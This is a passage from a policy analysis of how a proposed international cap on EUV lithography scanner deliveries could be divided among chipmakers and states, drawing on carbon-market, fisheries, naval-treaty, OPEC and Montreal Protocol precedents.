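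The upper limits are needed because ASML splits its sales and orders between logic and memory without naming firms. TSMC's share, for example, can't be larger than that of all logic makers together. The delivery and order figures are also by value and include machines other than EUV scanners. Even so, TSMC would clearly want the regulator to count wafers or installed scanners, while SK Hynix and Micron would want it to count new orders. Samsung has less at stake in the choice because it makes both kinds of chip.

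### Arguments for and against

Chipmakers that built fabs around EUV expected to keep buying scanners, and grandfathering gives that investment some protection. The case for grandfathering is weaker here than in most quota schemes, because a delivery cap does not affect scanners already installed. A fully equipped fab loses nothing and would probably earn more as chips became scarcer. Firms with new buildings still waiting for scanners do lose, but shares based on installed scanners give them no credit for those buildings.

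Connor's *Initial Allocation of Individual Transferable Quota in New Zealand Fisheries* describes how New Zealand divided its deep-water fish catch among seven companies and two consortia in 1983. Officials counted past catches, investment in vessels and onshore processing, and the jobs that went with that investment. A scanner regulator could similarly give some weight to cleanroom space that a firm had built for EUV.

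Grandfathering also needs little new information, at least if the measure is scanners, because ASML's delivery records would be enough.

The main attraction is political. In *CO2 Cost Pass Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector*, Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006) describe winning the support of large emitters as a main purpose of free allocation, both in Europe's carbon market and in earlier American schemes for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would be reluctant to sign a scanner agreement that their chipmakers opposed, and free allowances are a way to win those firms' consent.

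Basing shares on existing fabs and open orders keeps today's leaders ahead. If TSMC has 56% of the installed base and receives 56% of each year's deliveries, its share never changes. New Zealand limited any one owner to 20% of the quota for an inshore fish stock and 35% for a deep-water one. TSMC's share of scanners already exceeds both limits, so a similar cap would take allowances from the firm whose consent matters most. Reserving some scanners for new entrants would be a milder remedy because it would take a little from every incumbent. Letting firms trade allowances might help a growing chipmaker, but it could also increase concentration. ICSF's *New Zealand* describes how fishing quotas there accumulated in the hands of the larger companies.

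Basing shares on the number of machines also rewards firms that bought more than they needed. Using wafer output instead would remove the credit for idle scanners, but it would require inspections inside fabs. The objection about excess buying seems the least serious at present, because demand is so high that few scanners are likely to be idle. The early buyers also took a risk on an immature technology, so they have earned some of their advantage.

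### Free allowances in the EU carbon market

The larger worry is that free allowances give the scarcity rent to whoever receives them. The best evidence on how much this can cost comes from the EU Emissions Trading System, which requires firms it covers to have one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments issued more than 2.2 billion allowances a year, almost all for free and about 60% to power companies. Until 2012, each member state could decide how to divide allowances among its own emitters (Melnick 2024).

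Power companies raised their prices even though they got their allowances free. A coal plant emits about 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity. At an allowance price of €20 a tonne, generating one more megawatt-hour uses allowances the plant could have sold for €17. The plant therefore generates only if the electricity price covers both its fuel and that €17. When coal plants set the market price, the price rises by about €17, which the plant keeps as profit.

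Sijm and colleagues tested this on 2005 electricity prices. They estimated that German companies passed on 60% of the carbon cost in off-peak prices and 117% in peak prices, and that Dutch companies passed on about 80% in both. The 117% is probably too high, because gas prices were rising at the same time. Their market model gave rates mostly between 60% and 80%. They also used the model to estimate the profit from free allowances at €5.3 billion to €7.7 billion across Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands, assuming that companies received 90% of their allowances free.

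In the same model, power companies' total profits rose by €2 billion to €6 billion in a competitive market even if they had to buy every allowance, because cleaner plants earned the higher electricity price without paying the full carbon cost. The gain disappeared when large producers could use their market power. Existing fabs would resemble the cleaner plants, since they could sell chips at higher prices without needing any allowances. They would probably gain from a cap even if governments auctioned every unit, so it is hard to argue that they need free allowances as compensation for their sunk investment.

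Windfall profits grew in the second phase of the EU's emissions trading system, from 2008 to 2012. Point Carbon (2008) estimated them at €14 billion to €34 billion for power companies in Germany and €6 billion to €15 billion for those in the United Kingdom. From 2013 auctioning became the normal way to allocate allowances for electricity, according to Bruegel's *Europe's emissions trading system*, but heavy industry kept receiving free allowances. Carbon Market Watch's *The Phantom Leakage* (2021) estimates that industry's windfall at up to €50 billion between 2008 and 2019. Carbon Market Watch campaigns against free allocation, so its figure may be high.

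Free allocation has also been hard to end. In 2023 the EU decided to phase it out by 2034 for industries protected by a carbon charge on imports. The European Commission has since proposed giving those industries another four years, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Era of European industry free lunches needs to stop* (2026). A government that plans to grandfather scanner allowances for a few years and then auction them should write the end date into the original agreement.

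Windfalls from free allowances don't weaken the cap. In *Delaying the phase-out of free EU ETS allowances* (2026), CE Delft expects a longer period of free allocation to have little effect on the carbon price or on emissions, because the total number of allowances stays the same. A scanner cap would likewise slow the growth of chipmaking capacity by the same amount whether or not the allowances were free. Governments could also recover part of the windfall with a yearly fee on allowances, as New Zealand did by charging owners for all the fishing quota they held, whether or not they caught the fish.

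ASML may also take some of the rent. It has finished price talks with its main customers, and Dassen expects the full effect from 2028, according to *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

### Catch histories in New Zealand

New Zealand extended quotas to its inshore fisheries in October 1986, and its procedure is a useful model because the government had to cut catches at the same time. Officials took each fisher's recorded catches for 1982, 1983 and 1984. The fisher chose two of the three years, and the average became a provisional maximum quota. Officials then calculated

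guaranteed minimum = provisional maximum × (new catch limit / sum of all provisional maximums)

If the new limit was 60% of the sum, a fisher with a provisional maximum of 100 tonnes was certain of at least 60.

To close the gap, the government first offered to buy quota back, but at the prices fishers bid, NZ$100 million would have paid for only 60% of the cuts. The government set lower prices and got about a quarter of what it needed. It then offered about 20% less and warned that it would cut the remaining excess without payment. It eventually bought 15,800 of the required 21,500 tonnes for NZ$42.5 million. It took the other 5,700 tonnes in proportion to what each fisher still held above the guaranteed minimum.

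Some of that money paid for fish that nobody had been catching. For many species the provisional maximums added up to more than the catch in any recent year, partly because fishers had left out their worst year and partly because officials had accepted appeals. Connor suggests that this was a concession needed to get fishers to accept the system. Other catch records were too low, because some fishers had under-reported their catches to avoid tax.

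*ITQs in New Zealand*, by Mace and Sissenwine, describes fishing quotas that were permanent rights to fixed amounts. The government therefore had to buy quota back whenever it wanted to lower a catch limit. In 1990, when it needed a large and expensive cut in the orange roughy catch, it changed all quotas to percentages of the limit. Scanner shares should be percentages of the cap from the start. If TSMC owned a permanent right to 36 scanners a year, lowering the cap would mean buying back part of that right each time.

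Allocating quota by catch history also left people out. A new legal definition in 1983 had already excluded 1,500 to 1,800 part-time fishers, though this hardly changed the total catch. The government did not properly consult the Maori, who had a claim to the fisheries under the Treaty of Waitangi. They went to court, won two injunctions in 1987 that stopped the quota system from expanding, and reached a final settlement in 1992. A baseline of past EUV purchases would similarly give nothing to a new chipmaker, or to any firm in China, where export rules, not a lack of interest, have prevented purchases.

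### Inflated baselines and updated shares

Firms that expect a cap have a reason to expand before it arrives. Te Ara's *A new system* reports that New Zealand's fishers increased their activity when they learned that quotas were coming and would depend on catch history. They had time to do this because an official discussion paper listed individual quotas among its options in August 1983, 16 months before the baseline years ended.

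Chipmakers could inflate some measures faster than others. Deliveries would respond slowly because a scanner takes more than a year to arrive. Chipmakers could sharply increase signed orders within weeks, and at little cost if they could cancel later. If the baseline counts capacity, they could also raise it quickly by buying upgrades. The speed upgrade for the NXE:3800E adds 0.15 capacity units per machine, so a firm that bought it for 100 machines would add 15 units to its baseline.

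If firms were inflating their orders, ASML's data would show a burst of orders soon after officials first discussed a cap, from buyers with no cleanroom ready and no contracts for the extra chips. Those buyers would then cancel or postpone orders once the baseline had closed. A jump in total orders would be weak evidence by itself. New orders in the last quarter of 2025 were 2.4 times those of the quarter before, when no cap was expected, and a memory shortage explains most of that increase. The regulator would have to compare each firm's orders with its buildings and its customers' commitments.

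A cut-off date in the past is a much simpler defence, because chipmakers can't change what they had installed by then. The date should fall before the first credible reports of a cap, which may come well before the official announcement, and it should apply to upgrades as well as new machines. But an early date also ignores real growth. A baseline of 2025 deliveries would give memory makers a share of about 34%, although their share of current sales is much higher.

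Averaging deliveries over several years reduces the effect of any single year. Suppose governments announced a cap early in 2027, with no earlier warning, and based shares on deliveries from 2024 to 2026. If sales in 2026 grow roughly as ASML forecast in July, memory makers' share would be about 39%. That seems a fair compromise between TSMC's long lead and the recent surge in memory makers' purchases, and no firm could have adjusted its purchases to gain a larger share.

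Updating the shares later creates a different incentive. Sijm and colleagues point out that power companies had a reason to produce more if they expected governments to base future allocations on current output. This helped consumers because it discouraged companies from adding the full carbon cost to their prices. But the same incentive would work against a cap meant to slow AI chip production. If shares followed wafer output, each fab would gain future scanners by running more wafers now.

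Updating by installed scanners has less effect than one might expect. A firm with a share s of an installed base B, which receives the same share of a cap C, ends the year with

(sB + sC) / (B + C) = s

so its share stays where it was. The only way to gain is to add capacity outside the cap's allocation. With 65 units delivered each year and about 380 scanners in the world, each extra machine in the count would bring its owner about 0.17 units a year. Firms would buy up old scanners, keep worn-out ones on the books and pay for upgrades mainly to raise their count.

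The signs would be second-hand purchases and upgrade orders bunched just before each counting date, and old machines that print very few wafers. ASML could probably spot these machines, since it attributes part of its 2025 growth in service revenue to some customers using their scanners more. A past cut-off date does not prevent this second problem. The remedy is to keep the grandfathered shares fixed and make room for growing firms by other means, such as a reserve or an auction.

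### What to do with open orders

A signed order is a separate claim from a share of future caps. In March 2026, for example, SK Hynix announced a €6.9 billion contract for EUV scanners, with deliveries until the end of 2027, according to Seok. A Bernstein analyst estimated that this would cover about 30 machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix places record $8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines*. That is a fifth of the roughly 150 low-NA scanners that ASML plans for 2026 and 2027. If shares were based on past deliveries, SK Hynix would get no credit for most of the machines it ordered.

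The regulator first has to decide what counts as an order. ASML has a workable definition, since its backlog includes only system orders for which it has accepted a written authorisation but not yet recorded the sale (ASML, 2026). This would exclude forecasts and the recent expressions of interest in machines for 2029 and 2030. The regulator also needs to set a cut-off date, and the exact day could matter a great deal. A cut-off at the end of 2025 would exclude SK Hynix's contract, while one at the end of March 2026 would include all of it.

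ASML has nearly sold out its 2027 production, so a cap of 65 machines that year would leave about 20 orders unfilled. There are three ways to deal with them.

Honouring every open order is the least disruptive option, but it delays the cap's effect. ASML had €25.5 billion of EUV orders at the end of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. At €200 million a machine, that is nearly 130 scanners, or about two years' supply under a cap of 65 a year. Governments could recover the excess by allowing fewer deliveries in later years. If ASML delivered 85 machines in 2027 and 60 in each of the next four years, the five-year total would be 325, the same as under a constant cap of 65. The later cuts should fall on the firms that received the extra machines. A chipmaker with 13 allowances and 17 honoured orders would give up four later allowances.

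Scaling down open orders would cut deliveries immediately. Each buyer would receive 65/85, or about 76%, of its order, so a buyer that ordered 15 scanners would get 11 or 12 and leave part of its cleanroom empty. The method favours firms that ordered more than they need. If two chipmakers each need ten scanners, but one orders ten and the other 13, they would receive about eight and ten. Counting only orders placed before a past date prevents firms from padding their orders in response to the cap, but some may have already padded them because of the shortage.

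Compensation could make either kind of delay more acceptable, but the amount is hard to estimate. SK Hynix pays in instalments as each machine arrives, so a buyer with a similar contract would have paid little for scanners it never received. It would still lose the profit on chips it could not make and the cost of a building it could not fill. SK Hynix's contract works out at about €230 million a scanner, including installation and related equipment. At that price and ASML's expected 2026 gross margin of 56%, 20 lost sales would cost ASML roughly €2.6 billion in gross profit. Chipmakers' claims would probably be larger and harder to check. Any legal right to payment would depend on the contracts and the law governing them.

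If governments can accept a year's delay, honouring the 2027 orders and recovering the excess later looks like the best choice, because it breaks no contracts for that year and costs little public money. If the cap has to bind in 2027, New Zealand's sequence is a better guide than scaling alone. The regulator would tell each buyer its guaranteed minimum, offer a fixed sum for each delivery a buyer agreed to postpone, and then scale down orders only if the total still exceeded the cap. Chipmakers whose buildings are behind schedule would be the most likely to accept the payment.

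## Quotas for states

The governments that sign an agreement on a delivery cap may want to divide the cap among themselves before any chipmaker gets an allowance. Each could then divide its quota at home, as South Korea might between Samsung and SK Hynix. But nobody can calculate national quotas until the parties agree which scanners count for which state.

### Which state a scanner counts for

If ASML delivers one NXE:3800E, worth one capacity unit, to TSMC's fab in Arizona, the scanner could count toward the quota of the host state, the United States, where the fab stands, or of the home state, Taiwan, where TSMC is based. It could also count toward the quota of the state whose companies buy the chips, which is again the United States if the fab makes processors for Nvidia.

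Which state a scanner counts for affects quotas in two ways. A scanner installed during the baseline period raises that state's future quota, and one delivered later uses up part of that quota.

If scanners are assigned to the country where they are installed, TSMC's existing machines in Arizona raise the American quota, and any new ones it installs there use up part of that quota. The United States gains if it attracts fabs before the baseline period ends. Taiwan gets no credit for the Arizona machines, although its largest company bought them, but TSMC can expand abroad without using Taiwan's quota.

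If scanners counted for the chipmaker's home state, Taiwan would be credited with TSMC's existing machines in Arizona and would have to use its own quota for new ones there. The United States would get more chipmaking on its soil without using its quota, but only while Taiwan agreed. Taiwan's government could stop TSMC's expansion in Arizona by reserving its quota for fabs on the island. South Korea would have the same power over Samsung's fab in Texas.

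Counting by customer would change the totals most. North American customers provide more than two-thirds of TSMC's revenue, so about seven of every ten scanners in its Taiwanese fabs would count for the United States. Much of the memory that South Korea makes for Nvidia would also count for the United States. This rule is also the hardest to apply, because a fab's customers change from quarter to quarter and chipmakers keep the details secret.

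| Scanners count for | State that the Arizona scanner counts for | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | United States | States that attract foreign fabs before the baseline closes |
| Home state | Taiwan | Taiwan and South Korea, which gain control over their firms' foreign fabs |
| Customers' state | Mostly the United States | The United States, which also gets credit for most of TSMC's scanners in Taiwan |

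The parties should use the same rule to assign scanners to states in the baseline and in later deliveries. If they used the chipmaker's home state for the baseline and the host state afterwards, Taiwan would hold quota for the scanners TSMC already has in Arizona, while each new one TSMC installed there would use up American quota.

Earlier agreements differ in how they assign items to states. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers. It barred them from acquiring or building battleships above 35,000 tons, or letting anyone build them in their territory, according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). Such broad wording suits a size limit but not a quota, because it would count the Arizona scanner against two states. For total tonnage, the treaty counted each ship only against the navy that held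 it.

Under the US rule on AI chip exports of January 2025, known as the diffusion rule, chips normally counted against the host country's limit. But if a company had its own authorisation, its chips counted against a separate allocation instead. Eligibility for authorisation depended partly on where the company or its parent had its headquarters (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). A similar exception for scanners would probably undo the national quotas, since all five main buyers would be strong candidates for it.

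It seems best to count each scanner against the quota of the state where it is installed, because that state can admit inspectors, cut off the power or seize the machine, whoever owns it. ASML also reports its sales by destination.

This rule would give one of the largest quotas to Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state and which China claims as its own territory. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent for handling this. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A scanner agreement could give Taiwan a quota through a similar arrangement, but it would also have to state that China could not count Taiwan's scanners in its own baseline.

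### Formulas for national shares

Each formula below gives a state's quota under a cap C, and each reflects a different idea of fairness.

| Basis | State's quota | Idea of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing capacity | C × its installed capacity / all installed capacity | States keep the positions they have built up |
| Equal cuts from planned growth | its planned deliveries × C / all planned deliveries | Everyone gives up the same fraction of what they intended to buy |
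| Economic size | C × its GDP / the parties' total GDP | States share in proportion to the economies that will use the chips |
| Population | C × its population / the parties' total population | Every person has an equal claim |
| Negotiated ratios | C × its agreed number / the sum of the agreed numbers | A division is fair if every party consents to it |

The top two formulas can give very different results. Suppose one state has half the world's installed capacity and plans to buy 20 of the 85 scanners due in 2027, while another has a fifth of the capacity and plans to buy 40. The cap is 65 units, and each scanner counts as one unit. Dividing the cap by existing capacity gives the first state 32.5 units, 12.5 more than it planned to buy, and the second state 13. Cutting all planned growth by the same percentage gives them about 15 and 31.

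Planned growth is a better measure of what each state loses under the cap, but governments can easily inflate it by announcing fabs. Counting only orders signed before a past date would limit this. Cutting every state's past deliveries by the same fraction instead would produce the same shares as grandfathering, so an equal cut still favours the states that received the most scanners in the baseline period.

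For the related problem of limiting AI chips, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches some level of capability. Inspectors can verify that a chip is gone far more easily than what a working chip is doing. Greenblatt thinks a well-run comprehensive deal would be better, because it would leave chips available for safety research and ordinary business, but harder to verify. The negotiation would be easiest if each side had a good estimate of the other's stock, which Greenblatt expects intelligence agencies could estimate to within about 5%.

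One reply to Greenblatt was that two published estimates of Huawei's chip production in 2025 differ by 50%. Errors also matter more when cuts are deep. If a country agrees to destroy 90% of its chips but hides 5% of them, it keeps about 15% of its original stock instead of the intended 10%.

Counting is much less of a problem for EUV scanners, since ASML knows where it delivered each one. A single fraction would also be simple here, because the parties would have only one number to negotiate. But the argument works best between two sides that both have something to cut, and China has received no EUV scanners, so any fraction of its past deliveries would be zero.

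Quotas based on GDP or population would shift many scanners to large countries. If the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were the only parties, Taiwan would have about 1.5% of their combined GDP and 1% of their population. By either measure, it would get roughly one of 65 scanners a year, although it has the world's largest cluster of EUV fabs. China would get about 22 scanners by GDP and 47 by population. Unless China could sell its rights, most of those scanners would have no suitable fab for years.

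Neither formula is realistic alone, but giving one of them a small weight could provide a quota for states with no past deliveries. With 90% of the weight on existing capacity and 10% on GDP, China would get about 3% of the cap, or two scanners a year.

### Naval ratios and oil quotas

The Washington Naval Treaty is the best-known case of negotiated ratios. It set long-run limits on the total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers:

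| Power | Long-run limit (tons) | Ships it could keep at first (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 500,650 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 580,450 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 301,320 |
| France | 175,000 | 221,170 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 182,800 |

The treaty set limits for the three largest navies in the ratio 5:5:3. The starting fleets did not quite match this ratio, because the treaty listed by name the ships each power could keep. It also let the United States finish two ships already under construction and Britain build two new ones, in return for scrapping older vessels. The fleets would move towards the agreed ratio as ships wore out.

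A ratio for new scanner deliveries would also leave existing holdings alone, but each state's share of the installed base would change slowly because chipmakers rarely retire scanners. If a state held half of an installed base of 380 scanners and received 30% of 65 new machines a year, it would still have 41% of the total after five years.

Japan's admirals wanted 70% of American tonnage and got 60%. According to a history by the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan accepted this because the United States and Britain agreed to freeze their fortifications on many Pacific islands, which would make an attack on Japan harder. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship the Americans had wanted scrapped. American code-breakers had been reading Japan's cables and knew roughly what it would accept, so the ratio partly reflected the Americans' better information.

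The agreement reduced naval spending, and for some years the powers scrapped ships as promised. They also began to compete in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. In 1930 another treaty gave Japan nearly 70% in smaller warships overall, though not in the heavy cruisers its navy most wanted. Japan later demanded full parity, said it would otherwise end the existing treaties, and walked out of the London talks on 15 January 1936. The limits expired at the end of that year.

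The Naval Institute's history argues that by then the ratios had become measures of status as well as safety. A published ratio between rival states could cause similar resentment in chipmaking. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing on a formula and a date for reviewing it, so that a low quota would not look like a permanent rank. Japan's acceptance of 60% also suggests that states may take a smaller quota in exchange for something else they value.

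A weakness of OPEC's quotas in the 1980s was that they depended partly on each member's own report of its oil reserves. Between 1984 and 1988, five members raised their declared reserves by a total of 237 billion barrels, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data*.

| Member | Year | Increase in declared reserves (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|
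| Kuwait | 1984 | 26 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 64 |
| Iran | 1986 | 34 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 85 |

One explanation for the increases is that countries wanted larger quotas. Another is better exploration, which Oil & Gas Journal's *Six OPEC Nations Have 70.5% of World's Proven Oil Reserves* credits for the Saudi increase. The Los Angeles Times' *New Study Says OPEC Oil Production Capacity Declined 36% Since 1979* describes a report to the US Energy Department that found this decline. The finding doesn't prove that the declarations were false, because reserves can rise while capacity falls. But five such large increases in five years, when reserves counted towards quotas, look at least partly strategic.

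A government could not inflate its number of installed scanners so easily, because ASML has its own records. Plans for new fabs, like oil reserves, would be easier to inflate, and a formula that relied on governments' own forecasts would probably produce a similar wave of upward revisions.

OPEC members also ignored their quotas. Before 1990, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates together pumped about a million barrels a day more than their quotas allowed, according to MERIP's *OPEC Since the Gulf War* (1992). This kind of cheating is harder with scanners, because a state cannot exceed its quota unless ASML delivers the extra machine.

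The difficulty of renegotiating quotas is more relevant. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, OPEC reset its quotas largely in proportion to past production. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge*, the talks were so painful that members kept these quotas for almost ten years, although they no longer matched what members could produce. Production limits worked better within the United States and Canada, where regulators based them on verifiable well tests and reserves and had the legal power to enforce them.

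### A common baseline and the US chip limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how equal percentage cuts can work among many states. The parties set each industrialised country's baseline for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of chemicals, at its 1986 production and consumption. They weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, much as a capacity unit weights scanners by speed. The original text froze each country at its 1986 level from 1989, then required cuts of 20% and eventually 50%. The parties later replaced this timetable with a complete phase-out.

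Because the baseline year was over before the treaty existed, states could not raise production to enlarge their shares. One clause let a state add output from new plants to its 1986 figure if it had begun or contracted for them before 16 September 1987, had provided for them in national legislation before 1987, and finished them by the end of 1990. Its consumption also had to stay below half a kilogram per person. A scanner agreement could treat half-built fabs similarly, with a cut-off date for contracts and a deadline for completion.

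The protocol also let one state transfer part of its production limit to another, as long as their combined total did not rise. A company could then close a small plant in one country and make the same amount in another. A similar rule for scanners would let the United States pass part of its quota to Taiwan or Japan if it could not use that part because a fab in Arizona was late.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption an extra ten years to comply, during which they could use up to 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person. This let them increase their use even if they had used very little in 1986, which made the baseline easier to accept. But a longer deadline would do little for China under a scanner cap. Many countries could make CFCs or buy them abroad, while only ASML sells EUV scanners, so exempting China from a cap would help it only if ASML were also allowed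 to deliver there.

The Montreal model succeeded, and industrialised countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. Substitutes helped a great deal. Makers of advanced chips have no comparable substitute for EUV, so states would have more reason to argue over their shares.

The US diffusion rule relied much more on political trust. It put countries into three tiers, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists by name. The United States and 18 partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, were in the top tier and had no country limits. China was in the bottom tier with Russia, Iran and others. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), each middle-tier country could buy the equivalent of up to 50,000 advanced GPUs (the processors that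 train and run most AI systems), or twice that if its government signed a security arrangement.

These limits did not vary with a country's size. India, with 1.4 billion people, and Iceland, with fewer than half a million, were both in the middle tier and had the same basic limit. The extra allocations for approved companies would have eased this problem. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) sets out a limit of 320,000 GPUs through 2027 for some companies. Others, based in partner countries, could place up to 25% of their computing power outside partner countries, with up to 7% in any one non-partner country.

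The same tiers would hardly limit scanner deliveries. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States receive nearly all the machines, and all four would be free to buy as many as they liked.

The country limits never took full effect. In May 2025, just before most compliance duties began, the new US administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a later draft set tiers by the size of each purchase and would have required the largest buyers to invest in American AI, but the administration withdrew it in March 2026. Chipmakers plan fabs many years ahead, so they would have little reason to rely on scanner quotas that one government could cancel after an election.

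### China and the risk of withdrawal

ASML says it has never shipped an EUV scanner to China, where export rules have blocked sales since 2019. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed one might be operating there, but the US government has published no evidence (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Such a scanner would hardly affect the baseline, because one out of about 380 would entitle China to 0.17 units a year, and only if China admitted having it.

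China could fairly object that a baseline of past EUV deliveries reflects the export ban rather than Chinese demand. China is expected to provide about 20% of ASML's total sales in 2026 without buying any EUV machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. If shares were based on spending on all of ASML's machines, China would get about 13 of the 65 scanners under a 65-unit cap.

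The main argument against giving China scanners is that it could use them to build up an AI chip industry and then leave the agreement. MIRI treats chipmaking equipment more strictly for this reason, and the notes to the draft treaty published with the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies apply the same concern to any country that might join.

Equipment is a greater risk than chips. Suppose a state imports a million AI chips a year and each is useful for four years, so its working stock levels off at four million. If it leaves the treaty and imports stop, the stock falls to zero within four years. If it instead made those chips in its own fab, it could leave and keep a stock of four million for as long as the fab kept running.

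Scher and colleagues' draft would limit chip production for a similar reason. Spare capacity could allow a "breakout", meaning a rush to superintelligence before others can react.

A state that withdrew from the quota system would lose access to ASML's parts and engineers. ASML says EUV machines need constant servicing, so the state's scanners would presumably print less and less. ASML had a reason to stress this, because it was denying that a machine could be running secretly in China. A state planning to leave could also stockpile parts and train its own engineers first, so the need for servicing probably shortens the danger but doesn't remove it.

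Another objection is that any state can withdraw from a treaty, including the United States. But Taiwan, South Korea and the United States already have large EUV fabs, so one more scanner would add little to what they could do after withdrawing. China's first few scanners would add much more, which is a reason to treat China differently even if it is no more likely to withdraw than any other state.

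The parties could limit the risk by requiring long notice of withdrawal and stopping deliveries as soon as a state gave notice. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, which gave the other powers some time to prepare.

### What China could receive instead

Giving China no scanners would be easiest for Washington to accept. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the EUV ban the "single most important export control" on semiconductors, as Ayyub reported for Reuters. The ban also seems to be working for now. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) describes limits on how far Chinese chipmakers can get with older tools and new approaches.

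But giving China no scanners and nothing in return would leave it no reason to support the cap or to restrain its own efforts to build EUV scanners. ASML's Dassen has argued that tightening American restrictions on older DUV machines further would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an interest in this argument because it would lose sales under such restrictions, but the incentive he describes is real. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, China could also veto scanner deliveries to everyone else until it got something it wanted.

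A small share under inspection would partly meet China's objection, but even two scanners a year would add a lot of chipmaking capacity. If an NXE:3800E supports about 80,000 finished logic wafers a year, as in the earlier example, and each wafer yields 30 working large processors, two scanners could support 4.8 million processors a year, enough to reach the diffusion rule's basic limit of 50,000 GPUs in about four days. The real figure would be lower, because a fab also needs other equipment, memory and packaging, and would make other kinds of chip. While China stayed in the treaty, inspectors could count the chips and see where they went, but they could not stop Chinese engineers from learning how the machines work.

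Putting China's scanners in a fab in a third country could reduce this risk. A Chinese company could own the fab or have a right to its output, but China would lose access to it if it withdrew. This arrangement would need an exception to host-state counting, so that the scanners counted against China's quota and not the host's. China might still reject it, since the host could seize the fab in a crisis.

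Payment in chips fits the withdrawal argument better, because chips go out of date. It would also require a smaller change in American policy. In January 2026 the US government moved exports of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions such as outside testing and a ban on military use. Fudan University cites Maxwell Roberts, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who warns that officials would struggle to verify how China used such chips. A treaty that put inspectors in data centres would partly address that concern.

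The number of chips would be difficult to agree on. Two new scanners each year would keep adding to China's capacity, so the number of chips needed to match them would also grow. A fixed number of chips would be worth less than the scanners after the first few years.

Computing access would let Chinese users run work in data centres abroad. The host could end it within hours, so it would be the safest choice for the other parties and the least secure for China. The Fudan article already describes the United States as a gatekeeper that would let others use computing power only on its terms, and this kind of access would closely fit that description.

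| What China receives | What it keeps if it leaves | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Its own chip industry | China has little reason to cooperate |
| Two scanners a year in China, under inspection | The scanners, with declining output if servicing stops | Withdrawal risk and US opposition |
| Two scanners a year in a third country | Chips already delivered | The host could seize the fab |
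| AI chips | A stock that is useful for a few years | Agreeing on the number and checking their use |
| Computing access abroad | Nothing | Dependence on foreign governments |

Monitored chips look like the best opening offer. They give China something of immediate value, and the other parties can stop deliveries if China leaves the agreement. A guaranteed minimum over several years would make the offer more credible, given how quickly American export policy has changed. If China insisted on a share of the scanners, the next option would be a fab in a third country.

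## Quotas for firms, auctions and trading

Governments could also skip national quotas and give allowances directly to chipmakers. TSMC, for example, would receive capacity units each year and could put the scanners in Taiwan, Arizona or anywhere else the agreement allowed. Nobody would have to decide whether a scanner in Arizona counted as American or Taiwanese.

Governments would still care where the scanners went. A government with a national quota knows roughly how many scanners to expect, but under firm quotas it would have to attract them, so the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would probably compete by offering subsidies. They could also put pressure on their own firms. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, notes that a country can move the price in an international carbon market by taxing permit exports or subsidising cleaner technology, even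 if its companies hold the permits. South Korea could similarly tax or block the sale of Samsung's allowances abroad.

Quotas for firms also need an authority with power over every buyer, or over something every buyer needs. The Dutch government is an obvious candidate because it could stop ASML from exporting a scanner to a firm that had no allowance for it.

### Japan's limit on car exports

An exporting country's government has set quotas for individual firms before. In May 1981, under pressure from Washington, Japan announced that it would limit car exports to the United States to 1.68 million in the first year, about 8% fewer than in 1980. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry divided the total among the carmakers.

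*Restricting the Supply of Japanese Automobiles* (Matsushita and Repeta, 1982) cites press accounts that the ministry allocated 99% of the cars according to each company's exports in 1979 and 1980, with 1980 weighted three or four times as heavily as 1979. This favoured growing firms. A company that exported 100,000 cars in 1979 and 140,000 in 1980 would have had a baseline of at least 130,000, compared with 120,000 under a simple average. The ministry kept the last 1% to allocate as it chose, and reportedly gave it to Isuzu, whose sales had dropped while it reorganised its American distribution. A reserve of that size would be useless for scanners, since 1% of a 65-unit cap is less than one machine.

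Each company received a written limit and reported its exports every month. If a company looked likely to exceed its limit, the government would require export licences and refuse them for exports above the quota. The US Justice Department advised that companies obeying the ministry would not violate American antitrust law.

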